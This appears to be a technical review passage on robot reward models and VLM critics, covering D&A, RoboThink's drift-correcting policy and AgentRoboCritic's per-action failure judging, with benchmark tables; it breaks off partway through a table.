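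Hiding the text had a smaller effect on the other five models, adding between 3.5 and 8.2 percentage points for four of them and subtracting about 5 for Kimi-K2.5. Zhao and Yang also had their judges describe the visible changes before answering, with the misleading log still in view. Accuracy on the clips of lost progress rose from 72% to 77% for Gemini and fell from 58% to 51% for Qwen3.7 Flash. These results suggest that hiding the text usually helps, and that asking for a description first is unreliable protection on its own. Both studies used deliberately false text, though, and a true task instruction may distort a model's judgement less.

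### Comparisons with trained reward models

Memmel and colleagues also built their own benchmark, D&A-Bench, from 54 attempts at 14 tasks, half successful and half failed. The tasks include counting blocks, spelling a word with them and pressing the enter key on a keyboard. The results below are Kendall's τ on D&A-Bench, where higher is better, and the average error on RoboReward's five-point benchmark, where lower is better:

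| Method | Ranking on D&A-Bench | Error on RoboReward's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| GVL | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| RoboReward, 4-billion-parameter version | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Plain prompting | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Robometer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Pressing the enter key is hard to judge because a robot hovering just above the key looks almost the same as one pressing it. Only a small change on the computer screen shows that the press worked. D&A distinguished the successful attempt from the failed one, while Robometer gave them nearly the same score, and RoboReward and SOLE-R1 scored the failure as a success.

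D&A's lead on RoboReward's benchmark is less clear than it appears in the table. The comparison uses the smaller RoboReward model, and the 8-billion-parameter version had an average error of 0.67 in its developers' own test, slightly lower than D&A with Gemini 3 Flash. Memmel and colleagues also adapted the assessment prompt to this benchmark by adding its scale and hints on how to tell a 3 from a 4. They describe D&A with GPT-6 Astra as the best method on all three benchmarks, but their appendix shows it tied on this one with GPT-5.5, which also has an error of 0.63 with plain prompting and its highest reasoning setting.

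On RBM-EVAL-OOD, D&A reached 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.734 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 0.648 for Robometer. But Gemini 4 Argon did about as well with plain prompting. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Gemini's training data included RBM-EVAL-OOD, because D&A still improved the model's results substantially on D&A-Bench. D&A generally improved stronger models less, so it is unclear how much it will improve future ones.

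Plain prompting is now a strong baseline for judging how an attempt ended, but not for tracking it along the way. For their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored each video from an ordinary prompt, ranked final outcomes best, with a Kendall's τ of 0.695 compared with 0.473 for Robometer. But it detected only 24% of the moments when a robot lost progress. When the task's state didn't match the time elapsed, the scores of nearly two thirds of the evaluators mostly followed the time more closely than the task's state. An assessment that compares each moment with a written criterion should be less prone to this error.

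D&A's results on VOC, which measures whether scores rise through a successful video, are consistent with this. Plain prompting had the higher VOC on D&A-Bench, 0.96 against 0.91, even though it was much worse at ranking attempts.

### Training real robots on the scores

Memmel and colleagues first used D&A's progress scores to train a robot by trial and error. The robot had to put a piece of fruit in a bowl, but its pretrained policy, a VLA called π0, kept picking up an ice cream cone instead and succeeded 10% of the time. Like *π∗0.6*, π0 turns random noise into motion, so the training method could leave π0 unchanged and learn which noise to give it. D&A gave no reward for moving the cone, and training with its scores raised the success rate to 100% in about 90 minutes. When the robot was trained with TOPReward's scores instead, its success rate ended at 5%, because TOPReward gave high rewards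 to failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The other two tasks used recorded attempts. In one, a two-armed robot had to move a red book from a shelf to a grey box. The researchers recorded 50 good attempts, 50 clumsy ones and 50 failures, and trained the VLA π0.5 with a label for how good each action was, much as in *π∗0.6*. A version that only imitated the good and clumsy attempts succeeded 20% of the time. The researchers reported an 80% improvement with D&A, which means 100% success if they are counting percentage points. The D&A version also did better than versions trained with TOPReward or Robometer.

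Here the advantage is the remaining return minus a constant, the average return over all steps in the dataset:

A_t = G_t − V̄.

This avoids training a value function, but it undervalues steps near the end of an attempt. In the earlier cup example, the returns from the four steps were 1.0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. Whatever the constant is, the successful lift at the end gets a lower advantage than the missed grasp in step 2, because little progress remains to be made. The good result shows that training can work despite this flaw, at least on a task that mainly requires telling good attempts from bad ones.

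In the last task, the robot had to nudge a particular book out of a row, grasp it and put it on the table. The recordings included 100 attempts in which it disturbed other books before finishing. Memmel and colleagues kept the 35% of motion segments with the highest advantage and trained π0.5 to imitate them. Training on all the recordings produced a competitive success rate but slow movements. Successful attempts took an average of 18.8 seconds with filtering, compared with 28.5 seconds without it.

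In all three tasks, the policy received only the scores and none of the written advice.

### A planner that reads the feedback

The LIBERO experiment is different because the written feedback reached the model that chose the robot's actions. This planner, Gemini 3.7 Flash, controlled a simulated arm by writing short programs of up to 40 commands, such as moving the gripper to given coordinates or closing it. The planner saw the scene only at the start, and the program then ran to the end without adjustment.

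Memmel and colleagues used ten LIBERO tasks with 50 starting positions each and allowed 25 attempts from every start. They counted a start as solved if at least one attempt succeeded:

| What the planner knew about earlier attempts | Starts solved | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 | 11.4% |
| Its code and whether each attempt succeeded | 203 | 40.6% |
| The same, plus D&A's feedback | 257 | 51.4% |

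The planner's own history produced the larger gain, 29.2 percentage points. With it, the planner could avoid repeating a failed program but had to guess why the program failed. D&A's feedback added another 10.8 points, even though it came from a VLM that could be wrong. The success signal came from the simulator.

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The reported p-value is 0.00076, close to what a standard test gives for 203 and 257 successes in two independent groups of 500. But the 500 starts come from only ten tasks, and starts of the same task have a lot in common. The 54 additional solved starts are about as many as one task contains, so a large improvement on one or two tasks could account for the whole gain. The p-value is therefore much weaker evidence that the feedback would help on other tasks.

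Memmel and colleagues conclude that rich feedback is a more effective signal than scalar rewards. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the only scalar it tested was a binary success signal. Given progress scores of 20% for one program and 60% for the next, the planner could have built on the better one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 10.8 points such scores would have provided.

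The feedback probably also contained a score. This version of D&A is prompted to return a description of the failure, advice, the success criterion and a list of progress values, and the researchers added its output to the planner's history. Any of these parts might have helped. The success criterion, for instance, could have clarified an ambiguous instruction. To separate these effects, researchers could give some planners only the progress values and others only the advice.

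D&A also gave the planner information from 16 video frames that the planner couldn't see. Li and colleagues describe an experiment, PyRUA-REAL, that supplied such information in other forms to an agent revising robot programs. With only basic reports of the outcome, the programs succeeded 15.3% of the time on new layouts. With the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, they succeeded 45.8% of the time, and with video and records of the joint movements, 54.2%. Numbers describing what happened were therefore far more useful than the outcome alone, even without an explanation in words. The experiment had only four tasks, with one development session for each combination of task and feedback, so the difference between 45.8% and 54.2% may not be meaningful.

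More information can also make things worse. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Li and colleagues compared reports given to a programming agent on five simulated tasks. The success rate was 52% with a report organised by the robot's skills, 19% with one covering only outcomes, and 11% with a long report covering only the state of the scene. The outcome report contained more than a score, since it quoted errors from programs that had stopped early. The way a report presents a position can also matter, even if the information is the same. When the agent received information about the scene, the success rate was 40% with positions relative to objects and 30% with positions in the room.

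A planner may also benefit from feedback that has little to do with its mistake. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested this on 252 failed programs from a small code-writing model. Li and colleagues report that trying again solved 68.3% of the failures within five attempts, and adding standard advice for the type of failure raised this to 85.3%. Advice written for a different type of failure did just as well, at 86.1%. On another task, the robot had to grasp a nut by its rim, but the standard advice was to grasp the centre, which lowered the recovery rate from 97.5% to 82.5%.

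D&A's feedback is more specific than those templates, and its planner is probably better at using details. But the result shows why the LIBERO experiment needs a version in which the planner receives feedback on an attempt other than its own. If that feedback helped just as much, the gain would come from general advice or from prompting the planner to try something new.

Two other results in the survey favour explanations in words. REFLECT, a 2023 system, summarises what a robot saw and heard as text and has a language model explain the failure. On simulated execution failures, its planner's success rate at correcting the problem was 79.1% with the explanation and 41.9% without it. In CaP-X, another system, a programming agent performed worse when raw images were added to its text feedback, but better when a module described the visual changes in words. Language may be a good format for a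 planner that is itself a language model.

### Cost, delay and small distances

D&A is much slower than trained reward models such as VLAC. In tests with four Gemini models, scoring one attempt took 24 to 58 seconds on average and cost 1.5 to 6 cents. The delay is acceptable between attempts but far too long for stopping a motion that is about to fail. The cost also adds up when a planner makes many attempts. At 4 cents each, feedback on 24 attempts from each of 500 starts would cost $480. Memmel and colleagues add that commercial models give varying answers to the same input and offer users limited control.

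They also acknowledge that the VLM sometimes invents details. Separating description from assessment makes such errors harder to correct, because the assessor has only the text. If the VLM reports that the gripper is holding a cup when the gripper is only in front of it, the assessor can't check the video, so it can misjudge the robot even if its criterion is sensible.

The last limitation matters most for precise movements. A score based on a description can only be as detailed as the description, and Memmel and colleagues note that exact distances and spatial relationships are hard to put into words. D&A's descriptions are meant to include distances, but the published ones contain estimates such as "roughly 10 centimeters". If a gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a cup, an error of a similar size in the estimate could hide the miss or reverse the direction of the correction.

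## RoboThink: a robot policy trained to follow written corrections

The planner that used D&A's advice could respond by rewriting its program, but a policy that outputs motions directly has no program to rewrite, so it has to learn what a correction means. In RoboThink, published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to follow corrections such as "push right, slightly". They also gave the critic a table comparing how far the robot's commands should have moved the hand with how far it really moved, which is better evidence about small distances than a video.

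The main tests use a fault that shows up clearly in such a table. Zhang and colleagues added a small fixed offset, which they call a drift, to every motion command. The policy still plans the right motion, but the hand might keep ending up to the left of the cup, and the policy cannot detect the cause.

### One channel for the motion and another for the task

RoboThink's main policy, Fast-WAM, is a world action model, meaning it learned to predict how a scene will unfold as well as how to act in it. It plans 32 steps, executes the first 10 (called a chunk), and then plans again from new images. After each of the first three chunks, and then after every fourth chunk, the arm stops for about eight seconds while the critic, by default the VLM Claude Opus 5.5, checks for faults. The critic receives recent images, the user's request and the table of motions, and its prompt includes a warning that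 a constant bias may affect every command.

For each of the hand's six directions of movement and rotation, the critic reports which way the hand is drifting and whether the drift is slight, moderate or strong, which software converts to 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 in the units of the robot's commands. In one published example, the robot had to turn on a stove. During the second chunk, its commands should have moved the hand 5.7 cm to the left, but the hand moved 7.8 cm. The estimated drift was 0.15 to the left, 0.05 forward and 0.10 in the other four directions, while the true drift was 0.10 in all six.

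A fixed template then turns the estimate into a written instruction for how to compensate, with a brief description of the problem and its cause. The policy never receives the critic's own sentences. The template resembles LaGEA's fixed form and keeps the wording consistent. Zhang and colleagues used different phrasings in training and in the tests, so the policy could not rely on memorising the sentences.

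This feedback channel corrects how the robot moves, while a separate instruction channel corrects its goal. For example, if the user asked for the milk but the robot was told to fetch the cream cheese, the critic writes a new instruction. These instructions are written in a style the policy can already follow, so the instruction channel needs no training.

Once the robot has started on the wrong task, the policy often fails even when given the correct instruction, because its training data contains few such half-finished situations. When users changed the task after three chunks, the policy completed the new one in 7% of episodes. RoboThink therefore makes the robot retrace its steps first, by executing its past commands in reverse order and with opposite signs, with the gripper open. This raised the success rate to 91%. When the robot started with a misheard instruction, the critic's correction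 raised the success rate from 0% to 96%. The method assumes that the robot can reverse its actions, but some, such as spilling a drink, can't be reversed.

### Why an untrained policy doesn't follow corrections

A correction to the robot's motion is harder to deliver. Adding it to the untrained policy's instruction made the robot succeed less often, because the policy reacted to the extra text itself rather than its meaning. When there was no drift, even a 38-word note with no useful content cut the policy's success rate from 0.96 to 0.51.

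Other policies have the same problem. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, collected failed attempts by five VLAs in simulation and had a VLM write a correction for each failure. They checked 50 of the corrections by hand and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then repeated each attempt with the correction, with an opposite correction, or with no correction but a different random seed:

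| Share of failed attempts that succeeded when repeated | New seed only | Correction | Opposite correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The first column overstates the harm done by corrections, because corrected attempts kept the original seed and so were more likely to repeat the original failure. Comparing true corrections with opposite ones is fairer, and this showed no statistically clear difference for any of the five VLAs. A policy that used the content of the corrections should have done much better with the true ones.

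Park and colleagues suspect that the training data are the cause. A typical dataset pairs a whole demonstration with one instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", which stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and lifts. The policy can learn to use language only to identify the task, or to ignore it if the scene already makes the task obvious. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket made almost the same movements when its instruction was "xxx". *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that the requested object could be identified from policies' internal states, even though the robots mostly reached for a different object that they associated with the scene.

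One response is to leave the policy unchanged and search for wording that works. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, had a language model write 16 variations on a sequence of instructions, ran them on the robot and trained a VLM to produce the most successful ones. Another network predicts whether rewording will help, and the robot keeps its original instruction if the predicted benefit is too small. The method improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm in familiar environments. However, it can only elicit skills that the policy already associates with some wording.

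The alternative is to teach the policy what corrections mean. *RT-H* (2024) describes an early version of this approach, in which the policy first chose a short phrase describing its next movement and then an action to match. People corrected the phrases, and training on 30 corrected episodes per task raised average success from 40% to 63%. The policy learned faster from these corrections than from people taking over the controls. In RoboThink, a critic provides the corrections instead of a person.

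### Training on situations the policy gets itself into

RoboThink's training builds on DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to fix a weakness of imitation learning. A policy that learns only from an expert's demonstrations is trained only on situations that the expert gets into. After its first mistake, it may face a situation that wasn't in its training data and make more mistakes. If the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is as many as 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

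DAgger runs the policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, and adds the answers to the training data. It then retrains the policy on everything collected so far and repeats the process. Ross and colleagues proved that with this method the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, provided the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes.

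In RoboThink, no expert supplies the right action. Zhang and colleagues start from the action a that the policy planned and subtract the critic's estimate of the drift:

a′ = a − δ̂,

where δ̂ is the estimate and a′ is both the command that the robot executes and the target for training. Suppose that the policy plans to move the hand 0.30 to the left and the drift adds 0.10, so the hand would move 0.40. If the critic estimates the drift at 0.08, the command becomes 0.22 and the hand moves 0.32. (The real system would round the estimate to 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15.) In general, the hand moves

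a′ + δ = a + (δ − δ̂),

where δ is the true drift, so the remaining error is exactly the error in the estimate. With the wrong sign, the same estimate would make the hand move 0.48, nearly doubling the original error.

The policy then learns to output 0.22 in this situation when given a written correction to push right. The critic doesn't need a method for picking up a cup, because the plan comes from the policy. This also means the training target can't be better than the plan. If the policy reaches for the wrong side of a handle, subtracting the drift only makes it reach there more precisely.

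Zhang and colleagues ran 840 practice episodes on 21 tasks from LIBERO. The drift varied in size and direction, and some episodes had none. They never used the true drift as a label. Training changed only the policy's action module, which produces the motions, and a few learned markers that separate the feedback from the instruction. The world module, which processes the images and predicts how the scene will unfold, did not change and never received the feedback.

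### Making the policy use the text

Each situation in the practice episodes comes with only one correction, so the policy could learn to predict the right action from the images alone, without using the text. Counterfactual feedback prevents this by pairing the same situation with corrections for drifts that were not present.

For half of the training examples, Zhang and colleagues replaced the text with a correction for some other drift δ̃ and changed the target to a − δ̃. For another tenth, the text reported no problem and the target was the original plan. With a planned move of 0.30 to the left, the same image can then appear with three different targets:

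| Feedback describes | Target |
|---|---|
| A drift of 0.10 to the left | 0.20 |
| A drift of 0.10 to the right | 0.40 |
| No drift | 0.30 |

A policy that uses only the image can't match all three. The method produces these extra examples without running the robot again, because subtraction gives the correct action for any drift. This works only because the fault is simple. If the gripper had slipped off a handle, subtraction couldn't supply the correct action.

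### Results under constant and random drift

The tests covered nine LIBERO tasks that were absent from the feedback training, although the original policy had learned all of them from demonstrations. A constant drift added 0.1 to all seven numbers in every action. A random drift used a separate offset between −0.1 and 0.1 for each number and kept it fixed for the whole episode. Because random offsets are half as large on average, the untrained policy coped with them better:

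| Success rate | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Untrained policy with feedback in its prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Estimate subtracted directly from the untrained policy's actions | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| RoboThink | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Each rate comes from 45 episodes, so one episode changes it by about 0.02. Two further training runs gave 0.87 and 0.80 under the constant drift and 0.84 and 0.89 under the random one. The large gain over the untrained policy is therefore reliable, but differences of a few hundredths mean little.

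The same critic, Claude Opus 5.5, did less well when it controlled the arm itself by writing short programs. It scored 0.53 under constant drift and 0.58 under random drift, and cost $0.52 per episode compared with $0.13 for RoboThink. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 0.84 under random drift, about the same as RoboThink, and 0.78 under constant drift, which was somewhat worse. But its successful episodes took a median of 2.1 minutes, compared with 55 seconds for RoboThink, and it read about 1.2 million tokens per episode instead of 8,000. RoboThink still spent most of its time waiting for the critic.

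Without drift, RoboThink's success rate was 0.07 lower than the untrained policy's, a difference of three episodes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to false alarms, in which the critic reports a drift that isn't there and the policy compensates for it. One remedy is to call the critic only after a failed attempt. With two attempts per episode, this version reached 0.97 without drift, the same as retrying without the critic. It also reached 0.84 under both constant and random drift, compared with 0.07 and 0.40 for retrying without the critic.

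### What each part of the training added

The ablation used only an eighth of the practice episodes, except in its last row:

| Version | Constant drift | Random drift |
|---|---|---|
| No training, feedback in the prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Trained with feedback text, but without corrected targets | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Trained with corrected targets, but without feedback text | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Trained with both, and both modules receive the text | 0.02 | 0.42 |
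| Same, but only the action module receives the text | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Learned markers added | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Counterfactual feedback added | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| All practice episodes | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Training without the text left the policy worse (0.09) than it was before training (0.42). The targets contained corrections for many different drifts, but the policy had no information about which drift to correct. Training with the text but without corrected targets also failed, because the policy had no motions from which to learn what the text meant.

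Keeping the feedback text out of the world module made a surprisingly large difference. Zhang and colleagues found that feedback changed this module's internal signals about two-thirds as much as substituting the instruction for a completely different task did. The module had learned to predict a scene from a task instruction, so a remark about the wrist probably distorted its prediction. When they gave perfect feedback to the world module alone, the success rate was 0.02 under constant drift and 0.40 under random drift, almost the same as with no feedback.

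Counterfactual feedback brought the largest single improvement under both kinds of drift. With it, training the policy on about 100 practice episodes worked nearly as well as training on all 840, because each robot episode is reused with several different corrections.

Zhang and colleagues also checked directly whether the policy followed the text. They supplied feedback describing a drift before the first movement, when the robot had no evidence of one, and measured how the planned motion changed. They compared this change with the described correction using the cosine, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The untrained policy moved the same way even when they reversed the feedback. RoboThink's policy had a cosine of 0.95, applied about 90% of the described correction and reversed its movement when they reversed the feedback. A policy trained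 by DAgger without counterfactual feedback followed the text only partly, with a cosine of 0.58.

This test is more informative than a success rate alone because it shows that training did more than make the policy more robust to drifts. It also confirms the danger in the calculation above, that a policy that reliably follows true corrections will follow false ones just as reliably.

### Other critics and other robots

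Zhang and colleagues tried other critics without retraining the policy. With each of the six models they list in detail, success under drift was between 0.76 and 0.91. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, can't process images and received only the table of motions. Success was still 0.78 under constant drift and 0.76 under random drift, so the video contributes little to diagnosing this fault.

However, the accuracy of a critic's drift estimates correlated strongly with the robot's success (0.96 across ten critics). Zhang and colleagues measured every critic's accuracy on the same 1,100 saved inputs and used the same policy throughout, so this is good evidence that a better critic makes the robot more successful. The critic doesn't have to be right at once, because it can revise its estimates in later calls. Its first estimates in an episode had a cosine of only 0.72 to 0.82 with the true drift.

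The recipe also worked on other policies and robots, with smaller gains in some cases:

| Policy and robot | Constant drift, before → after | Random drift, before → after | No drift, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (a VLA), one arm | 0.02 → 0.53 | 0.24 → 0.70 | 0.98 → 0.89 |
| Fast-WAM, two arms | 0.07 → 0.73 | 0.30 → 0.48 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Cosmos Policy, mobile robot in unfamiliar kitchens | 0.00 → 0.25 | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.49 |

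Success rates on the mobile robot were low, but its policy succeeded only half the time even without a fault, and subtracting the estimate directly gave only 0.29 and 0.34. The two-armed robot uses the original policy unless a correction is in force, so retraining doesn't reduce its performance the rest of the time. Over all 50 tasks in the two-arm benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, success rose from 0.12 to 0.74 under constant drift and from 0.31 to 0.56 under random drift. Those averages include 36 tasks used in the feedback training. On the other 14, success rose from 0.08 to 0.69 under constant drift and from 0.29 to 0.44 under random drift.

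### Whether the words were necessary

The critic estimates the error as numbers, and a template turns them into a sentence, so the sentence adds no information. Each of six axes can have a slight, moderate or strong drift in either direction, or none, which gives 7⁶ = 117,649 possible estimates, or about 16.8 bits. Subtracting the estimate directly worked about as well as using the written correction, so the gain comes from knowing the direction and size of the error rather than from expressing them in words.

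Direct subtraction, however, requires knowing the robot's action format and the form of the fault. A policy that has learned what "push right" means can take the correction from any critic, or potentially from a person.

But RoboThink still needs that knowledge during training, when it subtracts the estimate to produce the targets. For the two-armed robot, Zhang and colleagues also had to write a new template that refers to individual joints. Using written corrections therefore moves this work from deployment to training. The paper doesn't test the same policy trained with the six estimated numbers as input instead of the sentence, which would be a useful comparison.

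One small result suggests that wording matters. On the two-armed robot, the policy followed feedback about random offsets poorly when the text numbered the joints, as in "left joint 3" (cosine 0.36), and much better when it used names such as "elbow" and "wrist" (cosine 0.88). The familiar names may have helped because the policy's text encoder had learned from ordinary language.

Words can also make the critic easier to train. The system in *FPC-VLA* (2025) converts numeric corrections into directional phrases because teaching a VLM to output continuous actions would require far more data and computing. RoboThink avoids this problem because its critic needs no training and only has to choose among a few directions and sizes.

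Robots can also correct similar faults without any language. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents PEA, which makes the robot perform 30 small test movements before each task. PEA pushes each of the six arm axes in turn, twice one way and twice back by the same amount. These commands cancel out, so the hand should return to its starting point. If it ends up 3 cm to the left after 30 steps, it is drifting by 0.1 cm per step. The size of each response shows whether the arm moves too much or too little for a given command, and the timing shows any delay.

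PEA then corrects every later command by arithmetic. On one group of LIBERO tasks, with faults such as a stiffer controller, an added weight or a delay, it raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 61.0% to 89.7% without training the policy. These faults differ from RoboThink's, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. But if a fault shows up in the arm's response to simple commands, a short calibration may take less time and computation than asking a VLM for advice.

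A policy can learn to correct itself without words. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress the images, joint positions and actions from a failed attempt into a vector that adjusts the policy. On real two-armed robots with a constant bias in their movements, average success rose from 7.5% to 45% using one earlier attempt and to 72.5% using up to six. This is close to what RoboThink does, but on real hardware and with a vector instead of a written correction. But a person can't read the vector or write a new one when the network is wrong.

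### Which failures a correction can fix

All of RoboThink's experiments were in simulation, and nearly all of its faults were fixed offsets. It performed fairly well when an offset changed partway through an episode. When a constant drift reversed, success was 0.71 with the critic and 0.09 without it. The 0.71 required an extra sentence in the critic's prompt explaining that the drift might change. Without that sentence, success was 0.51. When a downward force pulled on the hand while it held an object, the critic raised success from 0.41 to 0.59. But corrections can't provide skills that the policy lacks, and success reached only 0.20 when objects moved or obstacles appeared during an episode with a random drift.

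Errors of direction and distance may also make up only a minority of failures. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of two VLAs on unfamiliar instructions. In only 22% to 23% of the failing instructions, the robot reached for the right object but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force. In the rest, it misunderstood the task, chose the wrong object or stopped after the first part of a longer task. A correction like "push right, slightly" wouldn't help with these failures, though RoboThink's instruction channel might help with some of them.

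Kwon and colleagues also tested corrections on a real robot arm. A person watched a failure and wrote one sentence, which software turned into a brief numeric adjustment to the policy's actions. After the researchers moved the robot's base, the corrections raised success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 of 30 attempts to 30 of 30. The robot failed every attempt to fold a shirt or stack boxes, with or without corrections.

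When GPT-5 mini wrote the corrections instead, using the same kind of video, they didn't turn any failed attempt in the simulated tests into a success, even with up to 10 tries. GPT-5 mini is a weaker model than RoboThink's main critics, but it also lacked a table of commanded and actual motion. RoboThink's text-only critic did well with that table and no video. For errors of a few centimetres, measurements from the robot may matter more than the critic's ability to interpret images.

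Finally, a policy can follow corrections without succeeding more often. Park and colleagues retrained their five VLAs on demonstrations with a separate instruction for each segment, such as one describing a move to the left. The robots then moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for versions trained on the original instructions and 50% by chance. Yet corrections turned only 12.1% of failed attempts into successes, fewer than the 14.4% that succeeded with a new random seed. Following the correction was usually enough in RoboThink's tests because the plan was already right and only an offset prevented success, but ordinary failures are more complicated.

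The new skill was also narrow. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the robot received text instructing it to approach from the other side. In every successful attempt, the robot went over the barrier instead of approaching from the open side. The training text often gave directions of movement but rarely specified which side to approach from or which part of an object to grasp.

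Another option is to turn such corrections into penalties on the robot's motions, so that the policy doesn't have to understand them. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), people took over when a robot was failing and explained why, for instance that a mug should stay upright while the robot puts it down. The explanation went to a VLM rather than to the policy. The VLM used it and the recorded movements to write a small program that penalised tilting the mug, but only during placement. The robot then generated several possible motions and executed the one with the lowest penalty. With five to eight corrections per task, average progress on real-robot tasks was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

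## AgentRoboCritic: judging each action and naming its fault

A correction such as "push right, slightly" can't fix every failure, so choosing a remedy requires knowing what kind of failure occurred. REFLECT (2023) and AHA (2024) were early systems that explained failures in words. AgentRoboCritic, published in November 2026, goes further by judging every action in an attempt. It can do this because the model controlling the robot has to write down what each action is for.

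### REFLECT and AHA

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) first turns the robot's recordings into a written log, so the language model that explains the failure never sees the video. Software uses colour and depth images to list the objects, their states and simple relations such as "inside" or "on top of". An audio model labels sounds, such as something dropping. The log keeps only the moments when something changed or the robot finished a subgoal.

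GPT-4 then checks the subgoals in the robot's plan one at a time. If the robot missed one, GPT-4 reads the log up to that point and explains why. If the robot met them all and the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan. In one example, a robot trying to boil water had no pot to put on the burner. The log had recorded a dropping sound and an empty gripper eight seconds earlier, so GPT-4 explained that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

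REFLECT's explanations helped a planner recover from failed actions (see the section on D&A). They also helped when the plan itself was wrong, raising the planner's success rate from 56.1% to 80.7%. Both results come from simulation, where REFLECT had perfect object labels. For failed actions on a real arm, human evaluators accepted 68.8% of the explanations, compared with 88.4% in simulation. Without sound, the real-arm figure fell to 50.0%.

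The log would be little help in diagnosing why a gripper missed a cup by closing two centimetres to its left. The only relation it records between the robot and an object is whether the object is in the gripper, so misses to the left and right look the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that REFLECT is less effective for low-level control failures.

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes a VLM to judge subtasks from images. The model receives a description of the current subtask and a grid of pictures, with a row for each camera and a column for each key moment so far. It outputs whether the subtask succeeded and, if not, a reason, such as the gripper rotating to the wrong angle.

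The researchers created training data by introducing seven kinds of fault into successful demonstrations in simulation. The gripper failed to close, loosened its grip, moved to the wrong position, turned by the wrong amount, didn't turn at all, did things in the wrong order or handled the wrong object. Because each inserted fault was known, the software could fill in the reason from a template. This produced 49,000 examples from 79 tasks.

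Duan and colleagues then put AHA into three existing systems. The first generated reward functions as code and revised them using AHA's explanations of why the trained policy had failed. The second generated task plans and used the explanations to fix them. The third used AHA only to check whether a subtask was complete. Success rates were 22.3%, 36.7% and 5% higher, respectively, than with GPT-4 models in the same role. Because each comparison was between two VLMs, these gains show that AHA gave better feedback than the GPT-4 models, but not that an explanation is better than a score.

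AHA's lead over general-purpose models didn't last. On the real-robot failures in REFLECT's dataset, AHA judged success correctly 64% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o in the same paper. But GPT-4o reached 80% on execution failures from that dataset in *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), so how researchers present the images and the question must matter a great deal. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general-purpose ones.

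Free-form explanations are also hard to grade. Duan and colleagues measured how closely AHA's wording matched a reference answer and had another language model compare the meanings. But two sentences can share most of their words and still name different faults. AgentRoboCritic's critic must choose a fault from a fixed list, so its failure-mode accuracy is the share of failed actions for which it picks the same fault a person did.

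### Why an action needs a stated intent

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Yiyang Du and colleagues study robots controlled directly by GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that writes numeric motion commands as text. The software rejects any command that lacks a note stating its intent, such as "lower the last five millimetres and close around the purple block". For some benchmarks, the researchers used published recordings that already contained such notes.

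Suppose the gripper moves down and closes two centimetres to the left of a cup, without touching it. The verdict depends on what the motion was for:

| Stated intent | Outcome | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Close around the cup | Failed | Grasp |
| Touch the side of the cup with closed fingers | Failed | Alignment |
| Close the fingers beside the cup, ready to push it | Achieved | None |

The overall task, "move the cup to the shelf", isn't enough to judge a step by, because a robot could reasonably do any of the three along the way. REFLECT and AHA therefore judged each step against a subgoal from a plan or a template. GPT-6 Astra has no fixed plan to take subgoals from, so it supplies them as it goes.

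The critic, which is also GPT-6 Astra by default, computes

(y, m, e) = C(G, g, O),

where G is the task, g the stated intent and O the camera images from before and after the action. For a grasp, O also includes images of the lift that follows, since closed fingers don't prove that the robot is holding anything. The critic also receives the command itself, but not the final result of the attempt.

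The outcome y is achieved, failed, partial or unverifiable. If the action failed, m is one of seven failure modes and e is a short note, for example that a coin "remains beside the closed jaws". Du and colleagues applied this to 12 benchmarks and then checked whether a later action made up for each failure:

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Share of 12,163 failures | Later recovered |
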